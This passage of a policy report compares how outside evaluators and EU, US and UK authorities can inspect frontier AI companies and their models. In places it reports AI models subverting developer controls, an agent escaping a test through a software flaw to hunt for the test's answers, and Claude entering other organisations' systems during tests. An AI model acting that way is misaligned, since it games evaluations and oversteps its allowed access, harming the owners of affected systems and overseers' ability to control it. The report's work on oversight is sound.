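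Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a planned study of "subversion", meaning a model's attempts to undermine its own alignment or its developer's controls, or those of its successors. Apollo will ask whether training rewards subversion, whether tests can bring it out, whether it happens when OpenAI's staff use the models, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI gives Apollo access only for particular claims, models and periods.

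Transluce will review the tests that OpenAI uses to check its models for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is "not comparable" to an OpenAI employee's.

METR's first task at OpenAI is to look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful attempts. METR can set its own priorities within that run, and it will see saved copies of the model and records of both the model's behaviour and OpenAI's monitoring. A second assessment, of the monitoring systems, depends on agreement about its scope. On the blog thezvi, Mowshowitz quotes a footnote in which OpenAI concedes that the first task is "less expansive" than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed.

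Goodfire will help monitor and debug training runs. OpenAI says the work is mainly for its own researchers, although Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work, which is a fair description. Outside specialists who help a company improve its training may do a lot of good, but they do not give the public an independent check.

METR's place at Anthropic is the broadest of these arrangements, and Apollo and Transluce have published the fullest accounts of OpenAI's terms.

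| Term | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and Apollo Research | OpenAI and Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Six METR staff | Six Apollo staff | Transluce staff whom OpenAI has reviewed and approved |
| Duration | Began in October 2026 | Four months | Six weeks from early December 2026, with a fuller assessment intended for early 2027 |
| Access to systems | Company hardware, office space and internal systems, roughly as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have | Selected models, relevant code and data, and results from training runs | A handful of models, with raw chains of thought; selected tests; many records of past runs |
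| Access to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues | Employees whom OpenAI authorises; Apollo can suggest others | Researchers whom OpenAI has approved |
| Excluded material | Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Anything OpenAI withholds on technical, security or intellectual property grounds | Anything beyond the agreed list, unless OpenAI grants a request for more |
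| Publication | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrowly defined redactions | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information | Transluce controls the text; OpenAI can request redactions; no results about internal-only models |
| Protest against a redaction | METR can question it publicly without revealing the content | Apollo can explain how it affects the conclusions | Transluce can say publicly if it meaningfully affected the conclusions, and can appeal to OpenAI's executives and a board committee |
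| Accounts of the terms | CNA, UA.News | thezvi, UA.News | Transluce, Mother Jones |

The rules on talking to staff differ sharply. At Anthropic, a METR evaluator can follow up on something learned in conversation. At OpenAI, Apollo may not publish information from a conversation with an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal. There is a reasonable argument for such a rule, because employees can be mistaken and casual remarks are poor evidence, but it also gives OpenAI some say over which of its employees' statements Apollo can publish.

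OpenAI has accepted some limits too. It agreed not to withhold data from Apollo or redact findings merely because they are unfavourable. Transluce will publish a list of the access it requested and what OpenAI approved or declined. Transluce's full, unredacted findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce is taking no payment for the pilot, although OpenAI is covering the computing costs.

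The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious restriction, because part of the case for embedded evaluators was that companies can run risky models internally long before anyone outside sees them. Suppose Transluce were the hired evaluator in the earlier example and discovered the hospital problem while the model was still internal. It could tell OpenAI and the board committee, but not the public. If OpenAI then kept the model for its own staff, the public might never hear about the problem.

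### Has OpenAI kept its promise?

Several safety researchers think OpenAI has not given outside assessors enough access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors had "very narrow scopes" and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. None of the four could read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. If an employee not on the approved list approached Apollo, its evaluators would have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

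Von Arx said that conversations with employees help evaluators find their blind spots. An evaluator who can speak only to approved people will probably hear about the problems the company already knows it has to explain. An employee with information more awkward for the company has to approach the evaluator knowing that the evaluator must involve the company. The employee would be doing so a few weeks after OpenAI dismissed three colleagues, two of whom say OpenAI gave their contact with outside safety groups as the reason.

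Korbak called Altman's promise of employee-like access an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wanted to walk back quietly. He has an obvious grievance against the company, but Transluce, which has none, also describes its access as well short of an employee's. Mother Jones objects that OpenAI approves the members of some teams and sets different terms for each organisation. (Its parent company has sued OpenAI.)

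OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list, and that they have a way to get official statements about what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, wrote that the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

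The reply is a reasonable defence of starting small. Six outsiders with unrestricted access to a company's systems could leak a great deal, accidentally or deliberately, and a pilot is a sensible way to find out what goes wrong. But the reply doesn't explain why Altman promised more in September. There was also no settled standard, but Anthropic had published its terms for METR a month before OpenAI announced its programme.

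Mowshowitz is glad the assessments are happening and thinks OpenAI picked credible partners. His main complaint is that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. The work is therefore closer to evaluation than to an audit of the company. For instance, Apollo could establish that a model doesn't try to subvert its developers without learning whether managers ignored a warning before an earlier release.

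Anthropic's arrangement comes closer to an audit of the company, because METR can publish findings about Anthropic's practices and incidents as well as its models. But most of what the public knows about METR's terms comes from Anthropic. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, METR promises that its report will openly describe its scope, access and limitations. That report should make it easier to compare the terms with what happens in practice.

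### Who controls whom under a contract?

The company has most of the control. It chooses the evaluators and sets the scope, including which of its activities go unexamined. Some contracts let it block a conclusion or remove the evidence for one. It also employs the people whom the evaluator needs to interview, and it can choose a different evaluator next time if it dislikes the result.

An evaluator can refuse a company's terms, and a well-known evaluator's refusal would embarrass a company that had promised to admit outsiders. After gaining access, an evaluator can use publicity. The right to protest redactions therefore gives it some leverage, because a company that removes a page has to expect the evaluator to say publicly that the page mattered. Readers still can't tell whether the company removed a trade secret or the most damaging paragraph in the report.

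None of this lets the evaluator decide what the company does next. If METR found the hospital problem at Anthropic, it could publish a warning, but Anthropic could still release the model. Transluce can take a dispute about access or redactions to the Safety and Security Committee, but that committee belongs to the board of OpenAI's foundation. The Accord also relies on a board committee. Such committees are a real check because directors can overrule managers, but they are still part of the organisation they oversee.

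The evaluators' position has improved, but unevenly. METR had no right to disclose what it found about GPT-4, but by October 2026 it could publish findings about Anthropic without the company being able to veto them. Outside pressure from the Hugging Face incident and criticism of the companies' early demands probably helped. In May, METR published the *Frontier Risk Report* without any company's approval, but in June it needed OpenAI's approval for its GPT-5.6 Sol report. In both cases, METR's rights depended on what the companies had agreed to.

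## What can European authorities demand to see?

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 lets officials demand documents, data and sometimes the model itself, and fine companies that refuse. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. National authorities supervise most of the systems that the act classes as high-risk, such as software that ranks job applicants. A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed the rules for high-risk systems and gave the AI Office some of the supervision.

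### From a conversation to a fine

The AI Office usually starts by talking to the company. Providers of new general-purpose models have had duties under the act since 2 August 2025, but for the first year the AI Office couldn't enforce them, so it held informal "technical compliance dialogues", with mixed results. *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported an official's complaint that larger providers hesitated to share information, even the mandatory summary of their training data. By May 2026 the Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic about Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability, and still had no access to it. Britain's AISI had already tested the model, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. OpenAI had volunteered access to its own cybersecurity model.

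Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to enforce its demands, though companies have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. The law firm Wilson Sonsini reports that the office still prefers to begin with dialogue and may use its formal powers if that doesn't resolve its concerns.

Article 91 lets the AI Office request documents and any other information it needs to check compliance, even if it doesn't suspect a breach. Every provider of a general-purpose model must produce technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. If the model poses "systemic risk", meaning that it is capable enough to cause harm across the EU, its provider must also evaluate it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First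 Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that a request must state its legal basis, its purpose, the information required and a deadline. The request must also state the fines for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer.

If the documents aren't enough to judge compliance, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. It can also do so to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the act's scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts that can issue alerts by simple majority. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the AI Office must first consult the AI Board, which has one representative from each member state. The office's request for access must give the legal basis, purpose, reasons, deadline and possible fines.

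The act names a software interface and source code but is otherwise vague about what access officials can request. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (July 2026) is much more specific. Officials may ask for the model's weights, access to the computers that host it, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while they use it. They may also ask for every level of access that the company's own employees have. Altman promised outside evaluators similar access, but the Commission can require it by law.

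The company may not impose technical limits that seriously hinder the evaluation. The Commission can also make the company switch off any logging of what the officials do, so that it can't study their tests. Each request has to specify the technical means of access, so the regulation leaves open whether officials would examine the weights on the company's computers or take a copy.

The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the work. It may choose them through an open call, keep a standing list, or appoint members of the scientific panel directly. Experts need relevant technical skill, independence from AI providers and the ability to work objectively. To judge independence, the Commission must consider shared ownership, management or staff, and any contracts with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. A recent contract doesn't automatically rule an expert out, which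 matters because many people who know how to test frontier models have worked for the companies that build them.

A company can object to an expert but can't veto the appointment. The Commission may end it if the company's evidence "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert fails the criteria. OpenAI, by contrast, approves the individual Transluce staff who assess its models.

Once the authorities find a problem, Article 93 lets the Commission require a provider to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider can also offer commitments, which the Commission can make legally binding before closing the matter (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). If the Commission's evaluation raises a serious and well-supported concern about systemic risk, it can require measures to reduce that risk even if the company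 has broken no other duty. The AI Office might therefore be able to make the company in the earlier example fix the hospital problem, even though the company's own safety framework allowed the release. It would first have to show that the danger was serious enough to count as a risk to the EU as a whole.

Article 101 allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, if a company breaks its duties, ignores a request for information, refuses access to a model or fails to take a required measure. Christoph estimates that 3% of Alphabet's turnover would exceed €9 billion. The penalties in the Illinois act are far smaller.

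Before fining a company, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The company can see the documents behind those findings, with confidential information removed. Its outside lawyers and experts can usually see the full file. The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine, but each formal request for information restarts that period, up to a total of about ten years.

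The Commission can act before all this is finished if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the company appears to have broken the law. In that case, the July regulation lets it order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market. This comes closer to a power to stop a release than anything in the voluntary agreements.

Outsiders can prompt an inquiry in different ways. According to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), people who work with a model provider can report it anonymously, and companies that build products on its model can lodge a formal complaint. The public complaints tool doesn't accept complaints about the duties of general-purpose model providers. A university researcher who found the hospital problem could write to the AI Office but couldn't use that tool to allege a breach of those duties.

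### High-risk systems

The AI Act treats a system as high-risk if its intended use is on a list of sensitive uses in areas such as biometrics, education, employment, credit, policing and migration. A system can also be high-risk as a safety component of a product that EU law already regulates, such as a medical device. According to Wilson Sonsini, the amended dates for the main requirements are 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

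Companies will have to show that a high-risk system meets the requirements before they sell it. For most of the listed uses, they may do this assessment themselves. For example, a company that sells software for ranking job applicants can check its own documents and quality procedures, then sign a declaration that the system complies.

The rules for biometric systems, such as facial recognition, are stricter. A company may assess its own system if it has fully applied the relevant European technical standards. If those standards don't exist, or the company has applied only some of them, a notified body must assess the system. If the system is for police, immigration or asylum authorities, the public authority that supervises the market takes the notified body's place. AI in a regulated product goes through that product's existing checks, so whether a medical device's AI needs a notified body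 depends on the rules for medical devices.

Notified bodies are usually private firms. The company chooses and pays its notified body, but it can't set the terms as freely as OpenAI can with an evaluator. A notified body gets full access to the training and testing data. If it has exhausted all other reasonable ways to check the system, it can make a reasoned request for the trained model and its parameters, including the weights.

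Once a system is on sale, national market surveillance authorities can check it again. Article 74 gives them full access to its documentation and to its training, validation and testing data, as far as they need these for their work. They can see source code, such as that of an employer's hiring algorithm, only if they make a reasoned request, the code is necessary to judge whether the system complies, and they have exhausted tests based on the data and documents or found them insufficient. The AI Office does not have to try other methods before asking for a chatbot's source code, although its request must still be appropriate to the aims of the evaluation.

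These authorities can also order a company to correct a system or take it off the market. Many countries set them up late. Member states had to choose their authorities and contact points by 2 August 2025, but in March 2026 the Commission's list had contact points for only eight of the 27, as Marcelin found in *Enforcement of the AI Act* (2026).

### Inspections under Article 75a

The Digital Omnibus gave the AI Office powers over certain AI systems as well as models. These powers cover systems, such as ChatGPT, whose provider also built the underlying general-purpose model, and systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine. For now, the AI Office can use them mainly to enforce the AI Act's bans on certain practices and its transparency rules, because most of the duties for high-risk systems haven't started.

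The new text, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Article 75a* page, lets the AI Office enter a company's business premises, examine and copy its records, seal rooms during an inspection, and question its staff. National authorities must help inspectors who are obstructed, and can call the police. The AI Office can also order a company to give it access to a system, explain how the system works, and preserve relevant data. It can bring in independent outside auditors and recover its costs from a company that has broken the rules.

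The right to question staff could be particularly useful because an inspector can choose an engineer the company hasn't authorised to speak. Apollo may speak only to employees OpenAI has authorised.

But the right of entry covers only premises in the EU, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco. An inspector in Dublin may find useful records on a local computer, but can't enter the office where managers decided to release a model. To get information from California, the AI Office will depend mostly on formal requests and the threat of a fine.

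Under Article 75a, the AI Office can also ask for information by "simple request" or by formal decision. Answering a simple request is voluntary, but the AI Office can fine a company for an incorrect or misleading answer. A request by formal decision is binding, and the company can challenge it in EU courts.

### Checks that companies must arrange themselves

The AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them and have testers attack them, but it doesn't strictly require the testers to be outsiders. The requirement for outside testers comes from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that companies can follow to show that they comply with the Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI are among the signatories, while Meta declined to sign.

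Signatories agree to have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test models with systemic risk. This isn't required if the model is similar to, and at least as safe as, one that has already been through the process. Signatories may also proceed without external evaluators if they searched early and found nobody suitable, but they must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The evaluators need expertise in the risk, proper information security and a commitment to protect confidential material.

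The words "adequately" and "independent" leave a lot open. The AI Office held a workshop on what makes an evaluator qualified and independent, and later asked experts for advice on embedded evaluations. When it sent its first formal requests, it enclosed guidance on how companies should arrange outside evaluation, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, has described outside testing as an obligation under the AI Act itself. Meta could reply that the act allows companies outside the Code to comply by other adequate means.

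Article 37 of the Digital Services Act is firmer. It requires very large platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. They must give the auditors access to all relevant data and premises and answer their questions. If the auditors' opinion isn't fully positive, the company has a month to adopt their recommendations or explain in writing why it won't. Companies must later publish the audit report, but they can remove confidential information. OpenAI will have to pay for these audits because ChatGPT has been designated as a search engine. The audits will cover OpenAI's duties under the Act, such as assessing risks to elections and minors, but not the safety of the model in general.

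### What limits these powers

Authorities must state the purpose of every formal request, and Article 78 allows them to ask only for data that is strictly necessary to assess a risk or use their powers. If the AI Office were investigating one missing document, a request for the weights of every model OpenAI has ever trained would probably fail that test.

Article 78 also requires authorities to protect trade secrets and source code, keep the material secure and delete it once they no longer need it. The July regulation puts similar duties on appointed experts. These duties answer part of the companies' objection that outsiders might leak their secrets. They also mean the public may learn less from a compulsory evaluation than from a METR report.

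The AI Office must consult the AI Board, but the board only gives advice and can't block an evaluation. The EU's Court of Justice is a stronger limit, since it can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. For inspections under Article 75a, a national judge may need to authorise entry, but can check only whether the planned measures are arbitrary or excessive. Only the Court of Justice can decide whether the AI Office's decision was lawful.

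No court has publicly tested any of these limits. By early December 2026, the Commission had only sent requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. It had not announced a compulsory evaluation of any model or a fine under Article 101. The first serious dispute is about an exemption for research.

### The first requests

Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. The Commission said they went to more than 30 companies. Virkkunen later told reporters that around ten companies with the most advanced models received questions about safety, and around 20 received questions about copyright and training data.

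A company would be sensible to answer these requests, because Article 101 allows fines for ignoring a request about a general-purpose model, and dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) describes the requests as binding. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, notes that the documents were titled "Simple request for information". A company might take that title to mean that it could decline to answer, as it could under Article 75a.

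Two disclosures that summer had made safety urgent. In July OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, in which an agent had escaped from a test through an unknown software flaw and gone looking for the test's answers. According to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*, Anthropic checked more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three cases in which Claude had got into other organisations' systems. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests.

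On 9 November Virkkunen said that the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions the previous Friday, asking how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. Companies must report serious incidents to the AI Office, and she confirmed that they had. But she also said that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and that companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). A request for a company's incident records won't uncover incidents that the company hasn't noticed.

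Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

Any proceedings would have to deal with the AI Act's research exemption, which generally covers the research, testing and development of a model before it goes on the market, but not tests in real-world conditions. Some lawyers think the summer's incidents fall outside the act because they happened during internal tests. A Commission official argues that the act applies if a model escapes from its test environment and affects the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. Bloomberg's sources describe another possible argument, that the incidents showed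 a failure to assess risk during internal research.

The lawyers have a reasonable case on the wording, since an agent that breaks into a company's servers hasn't gone on sale. But an attack on real servers is hard to describe as a test that stayed in the laboratory, and the exemption should help a company less if the model involved was already on the market. If the exemption covers these incidents, the AI Office could also have little power over the risky models that companies use internally before release, the ones embedded evaluators most want to see.

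### Staff and expertise

In June 2026 the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds. Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that Virkkunen gave these figures in a reply to a member of the European Parliament. METR has six people working at Anthropic alone, while the AI Office's safety unit has to deal with around ten developers of the most advanced models and follow up on their incidents.

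Christoph thinks the office has far too few resources for its task and that qualified independent evaluators are even scarcer. He cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended having at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

The AI Office also has a lead scientific adviser and support from the EU's cybersecurity agency. It can call on the 60 members of the scientific panel, though most of them have university jobs. The Commission is building its own secure environments for testing advanced models, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Even a small team can make a company produce records that an outside evaluator would never see, but it needs skilled people to notice what is missing from them.

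More staff wouldn't solve every problem. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that the AI Office often has to enforce the law using definitions that the companies helped to set. The companies decide what counts as safe, which test result is conclusive and when to stop testing, and they don't have to disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public classification of such choices, so that officials could compare them across companies without telling each company what to choose. Hungary has suggested the more direct approach of placing EU safety teams inside the leading AI companies.

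## What can the American and British governments demand to see?

The American and British governments get their closest look at frontier models by testing new ones before release, which the companies allow voluntarily. Officials can also compel companies to provide evidence, mostly documents and testimony, usually to find out whether a company has broken a law that wasn't written with frontier models in mind.

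### What companies give CAISSI

The US Commerce Department's testing centre has agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. It announced the last three in May 2026, when it was still called CAISI, and said it had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit the commerce secretary's instructions and the administration's AI Action Plan.

The agreements let the centre test models before release, assess them again afterwards and do related research. By May it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced unreleased models. That number shows that the companies routinely cooperate, but not what the tests found or whether any company changed a model as a result.

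Developers often supply models with their safeguards reduced or removed. This is a big concession, because the tester learns what the model could do for someone who got past the safeguards or stole the weights. (Finding out how easily someone could get past them takes a separate test.)

The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, and experts from other agencies can take part. These experts may know things about weapons or cyberattacks that a private evaluator has no clearance to learn. But the public may never see the results of a classified test.

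The centre has no statute of its own, so the administration can change its job without asking Congress, and a company can stop sending it models without breaking any law about testing. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would have written the centre into statute, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026).

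### The executive order of June 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a second voluntary route for the government to see models early. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* (2026) traces the order to models that could find and exploit serious software flaws on their own, such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. Until then, the administration had resisted most proposals that might slow the industry.

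The process begins with a classified benchmark that measures how good a model is at hacking. The order gave several agencies 60 days to build it. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model scores high enough to count as a "covered frontier model".

The developer of a covered model may then give the government access for up to 30 days before anyone else gets it. An earlier plan would have allowed 90 days. The model next goes to "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together, and later to the public. This order is meant to let companies that run critical infrastructure repair their software before attackers get an equally capable model.

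The order says that nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, and it sets no penalty for companies that do not take part. But Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) warn in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* that a company that does not take part may find it harder to win government contracts or become a trusted partner itself. Mondaq thinks participation may become nearly mandatory in practice. That probably depends on how much a company sells to the government.

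The benchmark covers only hacking. It might well catch the hospital problem, but a model whose one dangerous skill was helping a novice grow a virus could score below the threshold. CAISI could still test that model under its own agreements.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert able to catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments. These centres already do classified work and don't depend on AI developers for money. The federation also wants the government to publish its criteria for trusted partners, since none are public.

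Keeping the benchmark secret is reasonable because a developer who knew the questions could train a model to score just under the threshold. The reason for also keeping the rules for choosing trusted partners secret is less clear.

The agencies finished the detailed framework by the order's deadline of 1 August, and the White House arranged to brief companies a few days later. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft, according to tportal's *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja*, a Croatian account of reporting by Axios. The White House said it would share the criteria for covered models only with the developers and researchers who needed them. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* pointed out that companies left out of the briefing might have to decide whether to join a scheme they hadn't read.

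The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News (2026) reported on the delay. The same was true on 13 October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* that outsiders didn't know which models it covered or whether it stopped developers from sharing them with foreign governments. Conner's title calls the framework a de facto licensing system, which contradicts the order's disclaimer. Without the text, outsiders can't check how much pressure the framework puts on a company to take part.

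### What the Federal Trade Commission can compel

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection and competition law, can demand information from AI companies without their consent. In October 2026 it sent civil investigative demands, a kind of subpoena, to Anthropic and OpenAI as part of an investigation it had begun that summer. An FTC spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas in CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

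The FTC wanted documents about safety incidents and safeguards, marketing materials, and content about privacy policies, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. It also planned to question both companies' top executives and send demands to other AI companies. Later that month, Axios reported that the FTC had demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

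The legal basis is the Federal Trade Commission Act, which forbids unfair or deceptive business practices. Section 20 of the act lets the agency demand documents, written answers and testimony when it investigates them. The ban on deception explains the agency's interest in marketing. If a company told customers that its safeguards were reliable while its own tests showed otherwise, the agency could argue that it deceived them. To make that case, the agency would compare the company's claims with its records, much as an auditor does.

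A company that objects to a demand usually starts by negotiating its scope and deadline with FTC staff. It can then petition the commissioners to narrow or cancel the demand, normally within 20 days of receiving it. If they refuse and the company still won't comply, the FTC has to ask a federal court to enforce the demand.

The company's chances in court are poor. Since the Supreme Court decided *United States v. Morton Salt* in 1950, judges have generally enforced such demands if the inquiry is within the agency's authority, the demand isn't too vague and the information is reasonably relevant. A company that fights can gain time and may get a narrower demand. Fighting would be riskier in Europe, because the Commission can impose a fine itself.

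The FTC can also demand information without accusing a company of wrongdoing. Section 6(b) of the same act lets it order companies to supply material for a study of an industry. In January 2024 the FTC sent such orders to Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI and gave them 45 days to answer. The study was about cloud companies' big investments in AI developers, but the FTC also asked about product release decisions and oversight rights. The agency could presumably use the same power to study how companies test their models.

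States also have consumer protection laws. Engadget reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI under theirs the day before the FTC's subpoenas became public. If the case goes ahead, they will be able to demand relevant internal documents through the court.

In the hospital example, the FTC could use these powers to demand the emails that show which managers knew about the problem and to question those managers under oath, which no hired evaluator can do. But reports of the 2026 demands mention documents and testimony, not access to a model. The agency would also probably act only after the model's release. It would have to show that the company had deceived or unfairly harmed consumers, and selling a model that is good at hacking doesn't prove either.

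The American government has the most access when a company agrees to let it examine a model before release with the safeguards turned off. Without that agreement, officials may receive only documents about something that has already gone wrong.

### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The most detailed proposal to change this is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July 2026. It would apply to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It provides for two separate checks by private organisations, and the biggest developers would have to undergo both.

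| | Compliance audit | Independent verification |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over three years | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending over three years |
| Who checks | A competent third party; neither side may have a financial interest in the other | An independent verification organisation (IVO) with a licence from the Commerce Department |
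| Main question | Has the company substantially followed its own safety framework? | Are the framework and the company's practices good enough? |
| Frequency | Every year | Continuous, with a report at least every six months |
| Access | Materials, records, staff and systems reasonably necessary for the audit | The same, on request; the report must describe any material limit on access |
| Maximum civil penalty for the developer | $1 million per violation per day | $1 million per violation per day |

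The compliance audit closely resembles the one in Illinois, and it has the same weakness: a company can pass by following a lax framework.

The verification organisation would have to judge the framework itself. The bill's standard is "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which it defines as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. A catastrophe is a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Only certain kinds of incident count, such as the model helping someone develop a cyber weapon or escaping its developer's control.

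This standard will be hard to apply. A model that speeds up medical research could pass with a level of risk that would disqualify a less useful model. Experts in testing hacking ability have no special skill at estimating the value of future medicines, and the developer has a strong incentive to overestimate it. Still, any rule for releasing a risky technology has to weigh its benefits somehow, and this one at least does so explicitly.

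The penalties for developers could be serious because they accumulate. A company that refused a verifier access for 100 days could owe $100 million, far more than the Illinois act allows for a first violation. The US attorney general and any state attorney general who opted in could sue for these penalties.

The Commerce Department would also have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had reported the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. But a licensed verifier would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, except for deaths or serious injuries caused by its own wilful misconduct. Some protection makes sense, because few firms would take the work if one mistake could bankrupt them. But this immunity would also prevent the victims of a careless verifier from getting any compensation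 from it.

Officials would see much more than they do now. The verifier would send each report to the Commerce Department and the company at the same time, so the company couldn't edit it first. The department and the US attorney general could ask for the full report and the evidence behind it, and the department could order an extra assessment after a serious incident. The text is confusing about the annual compliance audit. Under one clause, officials get a redacted report on request, but under another, companies must send the department an unredacted copy of anything they redact for publication.

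The July text would require a company to respond to a verifier's recommendations within 14 days, but it doesn't clearly require the company to follow them. The commerce secretary would have the strongest power, which is to suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A verifier that found such a risk would have to report it within 72 hours.

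The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office explains that a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, though the secretary could renew a final order by making a new finding. The company could seek an expedited hearing and then go to court. Violating an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and wilful violations would be crimes. The hospital problem might not qualify, since an attack on one hospital would probably fall below the threshold for a catastrophe. A model that could help a novice attack hundreds of hospitals would be more likely to qualify.

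### OpenAI's support and the bill's prospects

OpenAI backs the bill's requirement for independent audits but has not endorsed the whole bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. The company had not previously supported a federal mandate for outside assessment.

Companies may also like a federal law because it would give them a single set of rules. The July version would stop states from adding their own requirements on transparency about catastrophic risk, third-party audits and incident reporting, and is aimed at the laws in California, New York and Illinois. In Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026), the reporter Rebecca Kern says that a federal law modelled on the New York and Illinois laws would meet less resistance from the industry because OpenAI and Anthropic had helped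 shape them. OpenAI can want a single set of rules and still sincerely want audits.

On 19 November, Trahan proposed revisions that would let federal officials order a developer to fix inadequate safeguards, a power missing from the July text. The revisions would also expand independent verification. States could keep laws that protect people better than the federal one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). By the end of November, Trahan had released only a summary of the revisions.

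Trahan's new version would add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

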